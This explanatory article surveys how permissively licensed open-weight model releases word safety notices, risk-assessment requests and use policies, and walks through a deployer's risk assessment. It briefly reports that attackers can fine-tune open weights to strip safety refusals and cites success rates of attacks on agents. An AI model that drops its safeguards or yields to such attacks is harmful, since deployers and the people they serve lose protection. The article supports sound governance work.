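# Safety notices, risk-assessment requests and use restrictions in permissively licensed language model releases

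## What is a permissively licensed model release, and where in it can a developer say how the model should be used?

In a permissively licensed model release, a developer publishes a trained language model under a licence, usually Apache 2.0 or MIT, that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model for any purpose, subject to a few formal conditions. Many prominent models are released this way. Nathan Lambert's Harvard University lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek's models and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 under MIT.

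The developer, the organisation that trains and releases the model, gives up most of its control over the model on release. Many developers still publish guidance on how people should use it, such as a description of the model's weaknesses, a request to test it before deploying it, or a reminder to obey the law. Such a statement is a safety notice if it accompanies the model but is not a term of the licence.

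### Model weights and control over copies

A language model is stored mostly as numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well, and their final values determine how the model turns an input into an output. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models has 117 billion weights but fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. A model is open-weight if anyone can download and run its weights, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

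Companies offer many of the strongest models only through an interface that sends the user's text to a model on the company's computers and returns the answer. The company can therefore filter answers, close an account or replace the model. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy, which runs on hardware the user controls. OpenAI states on a help page that it does not receive the data people send to gpt-oss models they host themselves, unless they choose to share it. Users can also alter the weights by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. OpenAI warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their safety refusals, and that it could then neither add mitigations nor revoke access. It added that some businesses would have to build extra safeguards to match the protections around its own hosted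 products.

A developer who wants to influence how people use an open-weight model therefore has to act before release, through how they train the model or the text they publish with it.

### What Apache 2.0 and MIT permit

Copyright law gives the owner of a work exclusive control over copying, adapting and distributing it. A copyright licence lets others do some of these things, often on conditions, and anyone who breaks the conditions may infringe the copyright. Apache 2.0 and MIT are copyright licences that programmers used for ordinary software long before anyone applied them to model weights, which they fit imperfectly. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, point out that no settled precedent makes weights copyrightable, and they think courts are unlikely to treat them as copyrightable because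 copyright requires a human author.

The Apache Software Foundation released the Apache 2.0 licence in January 2004. Its text appears in *Apache License 2.0*, an entry in SPDX's public registry of licences. Each contributor gives the user a free, worldwide and irrevocable right to copy, adapt and distribute the work, and a licence to any patents that the contribution needs. The patent licence ends if the user sues someone for patent infringement over the same work. People who redistribute the work must pass on the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing attribution notices. The contributors give no warranty and exclude most liability, and the user is "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing the Work". This leaves the user to judge the risks, but the licence does not require any particular assessment.

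The MIT licence is much shorter, at 171 words according to *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016), a lawyer's commentary. The text in SPDX's *MIT License* gives permission to deal in the software "without restriction", including copying, modifying and selling it. The only condition is that copies keep the copyright and permission notices. The licence also disclaims warranties and has no separate patent clause.

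Apache 2.0 and MIT are widely used for model releases. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and found that almost 650,000 declared a licence. Of those, 61.5% had an open-source licence, a group that includes the GPL family, which requires modified versions to stay open. Another 12.1% had a licence that forbids certain uses. Among the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, Chae and colleagues found 61.4% under permissive licences, with 223 models under Apache 2.0, 63 under MIT and the rest under other permissive licences.

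### The rule on fields of endeavour

Neither licence restricts the purpose of use, and the open-source movement treats that as a matter of principle. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) approves licences as open source using the criteria in *The Open Source Definition* (2006). Clause 6 forbids a licence to stop anyone from using the program in a particular "field of endeavor", and its examples are business and genetic research. The main aim, according to the OSI's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), was to stop licensors from shutting out commercial users, but a licence that banned weapons research or automated hiring decisions would also fail the clause.

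The annotations also cover export controls. A conforming licence may warn users about legal restrictions and remind them to obey the law, but it may not make those restrictions terms of the licence. The OSI wrote this about export rules, not language models, and the annotations are not formally part of the definition. Still, developers of permissively licensed models now work within the same limit when they write safety notices, which can remind users how to behave but cannot add prohibitions to an open-source licence.

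An open-source licence on the weights does not make the whole model open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) definition of open-source AI requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data information the OSI requires. Lambert names some releases that go further, including EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo, which come with their training data and code.

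Some critics find even the Open Source Initiative (OSI) standard too lax. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, published on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that it allows secret training data, although he argued that data is to a neural network what source code is to a program. The OSI's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* answers that practitioners do not necessarily need the original data to modify a trained model. The dispute matters for safety notices because a deployer who receives only weights cannot inspect the training data for sources of trouble and has to rely on whatever the developer chose to write down.

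### Inside a release folder

A release on Hugging Face is a folder of files with its own web page. The table lists the parts a release may have, though few have all of them.

| Part | Main readers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | The software that runs the model | Store the learned parameters |
| Configuration, tokenizer and chat template | The same software, and engineers | Describe the architecture, split text into units, lay out a conversation |
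| LICENSE | Lawyers, compliance staff, anyone who redistributes | Grants permission and sets its conditions |
| NOTICE | Anyone who redistributes | Lists attributions to pass on |
| README.md, the model card | Engineers choosing a model, researchers, risk reviewers | Describes the model, its performance and its limits |
| Usage policy | Deployers and their lawyers | States how the developer expects people to behave |
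| Linked guide | Engineers building a product | Gives advice on safe deployment |
| Access form | The person who downloads | Records who asked and what they accepted |

In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* release, the text files are tiny compared with the model weights. Fifteen weight files take up about 65 gigabytes, and copies in other formats bring the folder to 196 gigabytes. The licence file is 11.4 kilobytes, the README 7.1 kilobytes and the usage policy 201 bytes. There is no NOTICE file. The README includes a one-line command that downloads the model and starts a server, and running it doesn't require opening the licence, the README or the policy.

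**The licence and NOTICE files.** A repository can name its licence in a LICENSE file and in the metadata at the top of the README, but the two do not always appear together. On the page of one Gemma 4 model, the user namton1727 pointed out in *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File* that the metadata named Apache 2.0 but the folder held no licence text, and asked Google to add it for people who redistribute the model. A developer could put a safety warning in a NOTICE file, but Apache 2.0 obliges redistributors to pass on only the attribution notices in that file, and under the licence its contents are "for informational purposes only".

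A model card is a document published with a model that describes how it was made, how it performs, and its intended uses and limits. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019, and Hugging Face later built it into its site as the README file. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* asks developers to record known limitations, biases and ethical considerations in the card, but developers interpret this freely. OpenAI's README for gpt-oss-120b is mostly a manual for installing and running the model. It says the licence lets developers "build freely", does not mention the usage policy, and links to a separate, longer model card for the safety testing. The closest it comes to a safety notice is a remark that the model's written-out reasoning is not meant for end users. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* card includes more on the page itself, with sections on intended usage and limitations.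 It also says that Google ran all its safety tests without safety filters, so a deployer can infer that the results describe the model alone and that adding any filter is up to them.

**The usage policy.** An acceptable use policy (AUP) is a list of forbidden uses, which may stand alone or form part of a licence. OpenAI's *USAGE POLICY* for gpt-oss contains no such list. The version for the smaller model opens with the hope that people will use OpenAI's tools safely, responsibly and democratically, and ends: "By using OpenAI gpt-oss-20b, you agree to comply with all applicable law." "You agree" is contract language, although the file is outside the licence. For earlier Gemma models, section 3.2 of Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* made a separate list of prohibited uses part of the agreement by reference, which turned the list into a licence-based use restriction.

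**Linked guides.** Some developers publish advice for deployers on their own websites, where they can revise it after the release. For example, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* offers ready-made safety policies, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that classifies content according to a policy the deployer supplies.

**The access form.** Hugging Face lets developers put a form in front of the files, which it calls gating. Users who wanted the files for the model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 model card* had to log in and accept Google's licence, and then got access immediately. Meta also asks for personal details and reviews them, which can take a few days, according to its *Getting the models*. A form makes it much harder for users to deny having seen the terms. But it suits a permissive licence badly, because anyone who gets the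 files may lawfully post an ungated copy elsewhere. Similarly, the OSI's position in its annotations is that a licence can't depend on users clicking to accept it, because software also spreads through channels where they can't click.

### Informing, setting norms and binding

Chae and colleagues sort the documents in a release by how each can influence people downstream. Model cards inform readers about what the model does badly, and readers can act on that or not. Acceptable use policies (AUPs) set norms. The developer declares some conduct unacceptable and relies on conscience, reputation or the disapproval of others to give the declaration weight. Licences bind users, because a breach can have legal consequences. Chae and colleagues warn against grouping all of these together as "transparency", since a well-documented release may still place no obligation on anyone.

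In their sample of the 500 most-downloaded models, 99.6% had a model card, 85% had an explicit licence and only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy (AUP) that the card or licence referred to. All of these AUPs came with either a custom licence or Google's Gemma models. Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, mostly carry Apache 2.0. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but the count excludes it because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. A user who read only the card and licence of a permissive release would therefore seldom have found a list of forbidden uses.

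Despite the 99.6% figure, the informing layer also often lacks detail about safety. Three quarters of the models had safety fields, but Chae and colleagues found that these often held general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may produce harmful content, and did not describe what the developer had tested or how the model had failed. The amount of safety documentation depended on which company made the model and was not meaningfully related to how many people downloaded it.

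The layers do not correspond exactly to the files. A model card can contain a request, which sets a norm, and an acceptable use policy becomes binding once a licence incorporates it. A risk-assessment request asks whoever adapts or deploys the model to examine its risks first. It usually appears among the factual statements in a model card, so readers can easily mistake it for one of them.

### From developer to end user

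The person who reads the folder is often several steps away from the people the model affects. Often, a fine-tuner trains the developer's weights further and publishes a derivative model. Others compress the weights to fit cheaper hardware (quantization) or merge them with those of another model. In one snapshot, the gpt-oss-120b page listed 62 fine-tuned versions, 54 quantized ones, 21 adapters (small add-on sets of weights) and 2 merges. Each derivative has its own folder and README, written by someone other than OpenAI. Hugging Face asks publishers of derivatives to name the original model in a metadata field called base_model, so later users can find the first model card.

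A host is a platform that distributes or runs models made by others. Hugging Face is the largest, with more than 2 million models according to its *Hub documentation*, and cloud companies run their own catalogues. Hosts decide what a visitor sees next to the download button, and some add terms, so two deployers can run the same weights after reading different terms. Hugging Face's *gpt-oss-120b* listing for the software company Red Hat's copy shows the licence and usage policy intact, with a slightly longer README. The *GPT-OSS-120B* entry in NVIDIA's catalogue places the download under NVIDIA's own model licence and mentions Apache 2.0 as "additional information".

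The deployer puts the model into service, for instance as a customer-service assistant or a tool for sorting job applications. Most safety notices address the deployer, since only the deployer knows who will use the system and how a wrong answer would affect them. One company may be fine-tuner, host and deployer at once. The end user normally sees the deployer's product and terms, and may not know which model is underneath. End users can report gpt-oss output that breaks OpenAI's policies through an OpenAI web form, but OpenAI cannot switch off the copy of the model that produced it.

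## What do developers of permissively licensed models ask of the people who use them?

Developers of permissively licensed models mostly ask users to test the model for their own purpose, put safeguards around it, keep a person involved and obey the law. They differ more in how firmly they ask than in what they ask for. Some state flatly that the model is not ready for the public, others ask deployers to assess the risks first or merely encourage good practice, and a few ask for nothing.

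Most of the requests appear in the model card, often under a heading such as "Out-of-scope use". According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a post from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), labelling a use out of scope carries less weight than prohibiting it in an acceptable use policy (AUP), because licences and terms of service generally do not refer to model cards. In these cards, "developers" usually means the people who build something with the model, not the company that trained it.

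### Statements that the model is not a product

The research group EleutherAI released the weights of GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. According to Analytics India Magazine's *EleutherAI announces 20 billion parameter language model GPT-NeoX-20B*, the group called the model a research artifact and advised against using it in production (serving real users) "without careful consideration".

EleutherAI added a fuller notice a year later, in a model card dated 9 February 2023 in the edit history of *gpt-neox-20b*. The card, *GPT-NeoX-20B*, states that the model is "not intended for deployment as-is", is not a product, and "cannot be used for human-facing interactions without supervision".

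EleutherAI calls GPT-NeoX-20B "not a product", mostly for technical reasons. It is a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text. It lacks the further training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions, so someone who types in a question may get a list of similar questions back. EleutherAI also warns that the training data, a large English collection called the Pile, contains profanity and lewd text, so the model may produce offensive output even when the prompt is harmless. EleutherAI tells readers never to rely on the model for facts.

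EleutherAI used nearly the same text, with stricter wording, for Pythia, a suite of sixteen base models from 2023 that it built for research into how language models work internally. *pythia-12b* states that "The Pythia Suite is not intended for deployment", without the words "as-is", and that it "cannot be used for human-facing interactions", with no exception for supervised use. The card for a smaller model, *pythia-6.9b*, repeats both sentences.

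### Permission and warning in the Pythia card

A few lines above that warning, EleutherAI permits what the warning seems to rule out. People may "further fine-tune and adapt Pythia-12B for deployment" as long as they comply with Apache 2.0. That condition adds very little restriction, since Apache 2.0 does not limit the purpose of use. EleutherAI then asks anyone who bases a fine-tuned model on Pythia-12B to "please conduct your own risk and bias assessment".

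The passages are consistent if the warning covers the base model as downloaded and the permission covers a derivative model that someone has fine-tuned and tested. The rest of the card supports this reading. EleutherAI explains the warning by saying it has not fine-tuned Pythia-12B for uses such as commercial chatbots, which a deployer can do. The card for GPT-NeoX-20B has the same structure and makes the distinction explicit with the words "as-is".

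EleutherAI declares the suite unfit for deployment, but immediately afterward it asks readers to evaluate the risks of their "particular use case", which suggests it expected some use. It also recommends that a person curate the model's output before showing it to others, so it evidently expected some text from the unmodified model to reach an audience. EleutherAI seems to oppose letting the public interact with the base model without a person reviewing its output.

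The card also doesn't specify how much fine-tuning is enough. A company could create a derivative model by briefly training Pythia-12B on its own support manuals, but the lewd text in the Pile would still have shaped the model's weights. Fine-tuning alone therefore can't show that a model is fit for the public. The risk assessment has to show that, and EleutherAI leaves the assessment entirely to whoever does the fine-tuning.

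### Requests to assess or test before use

EleutherAI also worded its request more firmly in the GPT-NeoX-20B card than in the Pythia card. The Pythia card has "please conduct", while the GPT-NeoX-20B card has "you need to conduct your own risk and bias assessment". Although the second sounds like a duty, both have the same status because each appears in a model card alongside an unmodified Apache 2.0 licence.

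The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute in Abu Dhabi, phrased the request as an exclusion. *Falcon-40B*, its card for a 40-billion-parameter model from 2023, lists "Production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" as the first out-of-scope use, and any use that people may consider irresponsible or harmful as the second. TII does not define "adequate" or say whose opinion of harm counts. Higher up on the same page, TII advertises that the Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use "without any royalties or restrictions". The two statements are compatible because the exclusion is not part of the licence, but a reader who stopped at the advertisement would miss the exclusion.

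TII used the same sentence under different licences. An earlier version of TII's *Falcon-40B* card contains it alongside a custom TII licence, which TII later replaced with Apache 2.0. TII's *Model Card for Falcon-180B* also contains it, and that model has a custom licence and an acceptable use policy. A deployer therefore can't tell from the wording of such a notice whether any binding term supports it, and has to read the licence.

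Microsoft released Phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, under the MIT licence. In *Phi-2*, Microsoft writes: "Direct adoption for production tasks without evaluation is out of scope of this project." Microsoft adds that it has not tested whether the model performs adequately in any production application. This is more useful to a deployer than a general warning because it identifies work that nobody has done. Microsoft had not trained Phi-2 on human feedback, and it wanted to give researchers an unrestricted small model for studying problems such as toxicity and bias.

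A year later the company went into far more detail. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Model Card* (2024), also for a model under the MIT licence, asks developers to "evaluate and mitigate for accuracy, safety, and fairness" before any specific use, above all in high-risk scenarios. It then describes several such scenarios:

- **Decisions about people's lives.** The model may be unsuitable where its output affects someone's legal status, housing, job or credit, unless the deployer does further assessment and corrects for bias.
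- **Expert advice.** Before using the model for legal or health advice, developers should assess whether it is suitable and build extra safeguards into the application.
- **Misinformation.** Developers should tell end users that they are dealing with an AI system, and can tie its answers to reliable documents.
- **Harmful content and misuse.** Developers should check outputs in their own context, use safety classifiers, and make sure that their applications do not break the law, for example through fraud or spam.

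Microsoft also highly recommends safety services such as Azure AI Content Safety, which is its own product.

The Phi-4 card is unusual in specifying the status of these requests. The last entry under its out-of-scope uses states that nothing in the card restricts or modifies the licence. NVIDIA's *microsoft phi 4 mini instruct*, a catalogue page for a smaller model in the family, repeats both the requests and this statement. Whether notices without such a statement have any more legal force depends on how each notice relates to its licence.

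None of the five cards sets a pass mark, requires the deployer to run a specific test, or asks for a report of the results. EleutherAI, TII and Microsoft ask for an assessment but let the deployer decide what it covers and what standard to apply. A deployer can reasonably claim to have complied after an afternoon of trying prompts or after months of structured testing.

### Conditions on contact with people

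MosaicML, which later became part of Databricks, released its base model MPT-30B under Apache 2.0 on 22 June 2023. MosaicML adapted the notice in the model card, *mpt-30b*, from EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B card and acknowledged this in a line above the notice. EleutherAI had ruled out human-facing use "without supervision", which MosaicML changed to "without further guardrails and user consent". MosaicML also wrote that the model was not intended for deployment without fine-tuning.

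The edit changes what a deployer would have to do. Supervision suggests a person who watches the conversation or checks the answers, which is expensive and limits the size of a service. Guardrails can be software, and users can give consent with a click. MosaicML does not explain what users should consent to, so a deployer who wanted to follow the notice would have to decide. It could be talking to a machine, seeing possibly offensive text, or having their messages stored.

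This borrowing also makes counts of notices harder to interpret, because two companies that publish similar warnings may have reached the same judgement separately, or one may have copied the other's model card. MosaicML said that it had adapted its text, but a developer can copy without saying so.

MosaicML also ends the card with a disclaimer, in which it denies responsibility for what third parties do with the model and asks readers to consult a lawyer before using it commercially. That request concerns the deployer's legal position and does not directly help the people who will read the model's output.

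### Encouragement to add safeguards

In their notices for two models from 2026, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, Google and Meta assume that people will build products with the models, the opposite of what EleutherAI assumes. Google DeepMind lists customer service chatbots, virtual assistants and language-learning tools among the intended uses of Gemma 4. Its requests to developers appear later in the notice, in a list that pairs risks with mitigations. On harmful content, it says developers "are encouraged to exercise caution and implement appropriate content safety safeguards" that suit their own product policies. It also encourages them to follow privacy regulations, to keep monitoring the model for bias with metrics and human review, and to explore ways of reducing that bias.

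In the list, Google DeepMind makes no request about deliberate misuse. It writes only that technical limitations and education can help, and links to its Responsible Generative AI Toolkit, a guide for people building with the models. Google's terms of use for earlier Gemma models, however, included a binding list of prohibited uses.

Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 on 10 August 2026, the date given in Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The model has about 30 billion parameters, runs on a good home computer and is designed for agents, programs that pursue a goal by taking actions such as searching, running code or operating other software. In *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the card for the compressed versions, Meta "strongly" recommends that people deploy the model "as part of an overall AI system with additional guardrails". It also recommends that they build evaluation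 datasets for their own use case.

Meta says it would make the same recommendation for other large language models, which suggests the wording is standard. But some of the test results on the page give deployers specific reasons to follow it. In a benchmark of attacks on agents, attackers succeeded against Muse Glimmer 28.4% of the time, compared with 25.6% for Gemma 4 and 40.3% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. An agent that can delete files or send messages needs protection against attacks that succeed that often.

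Google ran its Gemma 4 safety tests without filters. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested Muse Glimmer with safeguards that filtered prompts and answers, so someone who runs Muse Glimmer without any filter is using a different system from the one in those tests.

Users can easily skip the recommendation because the page opens with ready-made commands for nine programs. The command for the agent program OpenClaw includes an option named "accept-risk", and a user who pastes that command can have a working agent long before reaching the section on trust and safety.

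### Policies outside the card

OpenAI asks the least of users. In its usage policy for the gpt-oss models, it asks people only to obey the law and says it aims to maximise their control over the tools. In its longer model card, OpenAI describes the models as available under Apache 2.0 "and our gpt-oss usage policy", as though two sets of terms applied. Whether the policy can bind anyone depends on contract law, but the request changes little because people have to obey the law anyway. OpenAI also writes in the card that others who build with the models will make "their own decisions" about how to keep their systems safe.

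Alibaba took the opposite approach and wrote a long policy that a user of its Qwen models could easily miss. The text of Alibaba's *Usage Policy* does not name Qwen, but it covers the company's "open-source models", commercial and non-commercial, and its contents match what Chae and colleagues report about the Qwen policy. It bans the usual things, including child abuse material, fraud, disinformation, and help with weapons or self-harm. It also makes demands that go well beyond any of the cards above:

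- A licensed professional must oversee any use for medical diagnosis, treatment recommendations or patient care.
- Qualified professionals must review tailored legal, tax, financial or insurance advice.
- For high-risk decisions in fields like these, a qualified person must review the output before anyone finalises or distributes it.
- Users should avoid official law enforcement, predictive policing and surveillance unless they have explicit permission.
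- Users may not infer people's emotions at work or in education, unless the law allows it.

The human-review rule is more specific than "conduct your own risk assessment", because an outsider could check whether a clinic had a doctor read the output. But much of the policy is written for a service with accounts. Alibaba forbids creating several accounts to evade restrictions, and lists account restrictions and content removal among the penalties. It can't impose either penalty on someone running Qwen on their own hardware. Alibaba also reserves the right to change the policy and treats continued use as consent, although someone who downloaded the weights a year ago has no reason to look at the page again.

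Another page, Alibaba's *Model Governance*, has a section on prohibited uses of Qwen, which states that the model is for "lawful, constructive purposes" and that people must not use it to cause harm. Alibaba has published its expectations in at least two places on the web, but the Qwen model cards in Chae and colleagues' sample mention no usage policy, although adding a link to each card would have taken little effort.

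Chae and colleagues compared the Qwen policy with the rules for Llama 4, Gemma, DeepSeek and Stable Diffusion. All five cover harm to others, breaking the law and deception, and they differ mostly in what they add. Qwen's policy adds rules on high-risk uses, abuse of the platform and the protection of minors. The other four are part of a licence or terms of use, whereas Alibaba placed its policy alongside the Apache 2.0 licence, which already permits every use.

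Some companies choose an arrangement between these two and end an Apache 2.0 card with a pointer to their general AUPs.

### Releases without a request

Klyman's table *Foundation Models Without Acceptable Use Policies*, from the same Stanford post, lists what seven developers wrote about intended use in place of an AUP. Five of the models had permissive licences: GPT-NeoX-20B, Phi-2, MPT-30B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and xAI's Grok-1. The table quotes notices like those above for the first three and gives "N/A" for Mixtral and Grok-1, both under Apache 2.0.

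The table describes the cards as they stood in April 2024 and covers only statements of intended use, so an "N/A" does not rule out other kinds of warning. It still shows that developers could publish prominent models without asking deployers for anything. They had no legal need to ask, since Apache 2.0 already makes users responsible for deciding whether their use is appropriate. Deployers of Grok-1 and GPT-NeoX-20B bear the same responsibility under the licence, but GPT-NeoX-20B's developers also remind deployers of it and describe some of the model's faults.

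The other two entries concern models outside the permissive group. Meta released MusicGen-Large, a music generator, under a non-commercial licence. Klyman quotes a request that people not use it in applications "without further risk evaluation and mitigation", followed by a ban on knowingly making music that creates a hostile environment for people. Alibaba's Qwen-VL had its own licence agreement, and Klyman found only a statement that people were free to use the model, including commercially. Risk-assessment requests therefore also appear in some releases with restrictive licences, but not in all of them.

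### How the requests overlap

Most developers ask for more than one thing. The table groups the requests by what a deployer would have to do.

| Request | Where it appears | Example of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Assess or test the model first | GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia, Falcon-40B, Phi-2, Phi-4, Muse Glimmer | "your own risk and bias assessment" (Pythia) |
| Fine-tune it first | MPT-30B, Falcon-40B | "not intended for deployment without finetuning" (MPT-30B) |
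| Add safeguards | Falcon-40B, MPT-30B, Phi-4, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer | "guardrails and appropriate precautions" (Falcon-40B) |
| Have a person review output | GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia, Gemma 4, Alibaba's policy | "having a human curate the outputs" (Pythia) |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI or its output | GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia, Phi-4 | "Please inform your audience" (Pythia) |
| Obey the law | Phi-4, gpt-oss, Gemma 4 (privacy rules), Alibaba's policy | "comply with all applicable law" (gpt-oss) |

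The firmness of a notice is a poor guide to a model's capabilities. EleutherAI wrote some of the firmest language for GPT-NeoX-20B, which scored 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Meta merely recommends guardrails for Muse Glimmer, which can write software and operate a computer. The early warnings were mainly about models that were unreliable and offensive, and so plainly unfit to talk to customers. Newer models have had safety training and behave much better in ordinary conversation, so "not a product" would no longer be true of them, but they can do more serious harm through misuse or mistakes.

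Between 2023 and 2026, the typical request in these cards moved from "do not deploy this model as it is" to "deploy it inside a system with safeguards". A handful of cards is too small a sample to show that the whole field moved the same way, and Falcon-40B's card already contained both ideas in 2023.

The older notices still matter because people still download the models. Hugging Face showed 878,866 downloads in a month for GPT-NeoX-20B and 911,361 for Phi-2, compared with 803,209 for the base version of Gemma 4 31B, though the three counts may come from different months. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people read the notices, since software can fetch the weights without anyone opening the model card. But a new project can easily start with a model whose only safety advice dates from 2023.

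### What a survey of 500 cards can show

The examples above show the range of notices but not how common each is. In their survey of the 500 most-downloaded models, Chae and colleagues searched the model cards for safety-related words. They took the words from a risk-management guide for generative AI by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and sorted them into twelve categories, such as data privacy and harmful bias.

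The most common category was information security, with matching words in the documentation of 288 models. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers came second with 256, and harmful bias third with 183. Chae and colleagues found more of these words in cards from Meta and Google than in those for Qwen. In a comparison of their full text, the cards also grouped largely by company, which suggests that each company has a house style for its cards.

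Chae and colleagues fitted several statistical models to predict the number of safety words in a model's documentation from its downloads. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation, and the researchers conclude that user demand does not drive documentation. If they are right, developers who write thin model cards lose few downloads as a result and have little commercial reason to improve the cards.

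The word counts need caution because many of the search terms also have ordinary meanings. The terms for CBRN dangers include any word beginning with "capabilit", and "capabilities" is also on the list for information security. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 card uses the heading "Core Capabilities" to introduce features like coding and image recognition, and that heading would match both categories. Such matches probably help explain why those two categories ranked highest. Microsoft's Phi-4 card mentions "synthetic" training data, and "synthetic" is a search term for obscene and abusive content. The same card recommends the model for "constrained environments", meaning computers with little memory, and that phrase would match the environmental impacts category.

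The search also misses much of what developers ask for, because its list of terms leaves out "risk", "assessment", "evaluation", "safeguard" and "guardrail". Neither TII's sentence about production use "without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" nor Microsoft's sentence about Phi-2 contains a search term. The survey therefore can't show how many of the 500 models came with a risk-assessment request, and a card with a precise and useful request could score lower than one that describes the model's features at length.

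The finding about popularity depends on the same counts. Random errors in them would make any link between downloads and documentation look weaker, so a modest link might go undetected. The figures for AUPs and licences are more reliable, because whether a card refers to a policy is a yes-or-no question.

Chae and colleagues, who do not treat a high word count as proof of quality, propose replacing general disclaimers with a standard "safety card". Developers would use it to report specific results, such as how often the model refuses a harmful request presented as role play, along with discouraged uses, known failures and recommendations to downstream users. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers would still report on themselves and could choose flattering results. Even so, knowing which tests a model had failed would give deployers a place to start a risk assessment, something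 most of the notices above do not provide.

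## What would a deployer who honoured a risk-assessment request have to do?

A deployer who honoured a risk-assessment request would have to describe the planned use and the people it affects, list the harms that could follow, rate their likelihood and severity, and decide in advance how much failure to accept. They would then test the finished system, decide whether to launch it, keep a record, and repeat the work after any significant change. The notices don't specify a method, a pass mark or who should receive the results, so the deployer has to find a procedure elsewhere.

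### Published frameworks

The broadest guide to generative AI risks is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency. Chae and colleagues took their search words from it. It accompanies a general AI framework from January 2023, and both are voluntary. It lists risks such as confabulation (false statements made with confidence) and leaks of personal data, and suggests actions under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

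NIST is revising the general framework, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, which still lists the 2024 guide as the one for generative AI. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the general framework, according to a notice above *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). A later edition of the 2024 guide might also drop its categories for information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts, so deployers worried about those harms should keep them on their own lists.

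*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) offers a more practical method. A RiskCard is a short form describing one risk, such as hate speech. It lists who could be harmed and how, the conditions needed for that harm to occur, and a sample prompt with a harmful answer. An assessor picks the cards that fit the planned use, tries to provoke each failure and records the results. The researchers wrote the sample prompts for their starter set partly by experimenting with GPT-NeoX-20B, whose model card includes an instruction for users to conduct a risk and bias assessment.

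A coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups wrote *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* for the Partnership on AI. The guidance lists what model developers should test and publish, and adds that people who build applications still need to evaluate the risks of their particular use.

None of these guides sets a numerical pass mark. NIST refers to the organisation's own risk tolerance, and the RiskCards procedure ends with a report and has no step for deciding whether the results are good enough.

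### Describing the use and listing the harms

Suppose an insurer wants to run a customer chat service on a model released under Apache 2.0. In this invented example, customers send 200,000 messages a day and use 0.5% of them, or 1,000, to seek harmful help, such as advice on staging a burglary or wording a false injury claim.

Derczynski and colleagues start with a written description of the application, the exact model and its settings. They suggest asking who the users are, what those users will type in and do with the answers, and who is liable if an answer is wrong. The insurer might write that the service explains policies and claims to adult customers in English and Spanish, and that it can read policy documents but not customer records. Each detail affects the risks. For example, the service can't leak customer records if it can't read them.

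The people affected include some who never use the service. Derczynski and colleagues list people described in generated text as a separate group, and consider them especially vulnerable because they may not know the text exists. For the insurer, this group includes the other driver in a customer's account of a crash.

NIST recommends considering past incidents and foreseeable misuse, as well as the intended use, when listing possible harms. The insurer cannot limit its list to insurance, because a general-purpose model can also answer questions about medicines or computer viruses unless something stops it.

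NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Both depend on the setting. Derczynski and colleagues point out that a false statement may matter little in a piece of fiction but a great deal when someone asks about politics. A customer who cancels other cover after a wrong answer from the insurer could lose a house's value. Part of the insurer's list might look like this:

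| Harm | Who suffers | Likelihood | Severity | Limit set before testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statement about what a policy covers | Customers who rely on it | High | Medium to high | 1% of ordinary answers |
| Help with a false claim | The insurer and its other customers | Medium | Medium | One failure a day |
| Private details about a third party | The person described | Low | High | No known way to trigger it |
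| Poor reply to a customer who mentions suicide | The customer | Low | Very high | Every test message reaches a trained person |

These ratings are judgements, and before launch the insurer has little evidence of how likely each harm is. Transcripts from its call centre and assessors with relevant knowledge would help. Derczynski and colleagues recommend that people who know data protection law assess leaks of sensitive data, and that members of the affected groups assess harmful stereotypes.

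The insurer sets its failure limits before testing because a team that has already seen three failures and is close to launch can easily persuade itself that three is acceptable.

### Testing the system that customers will use

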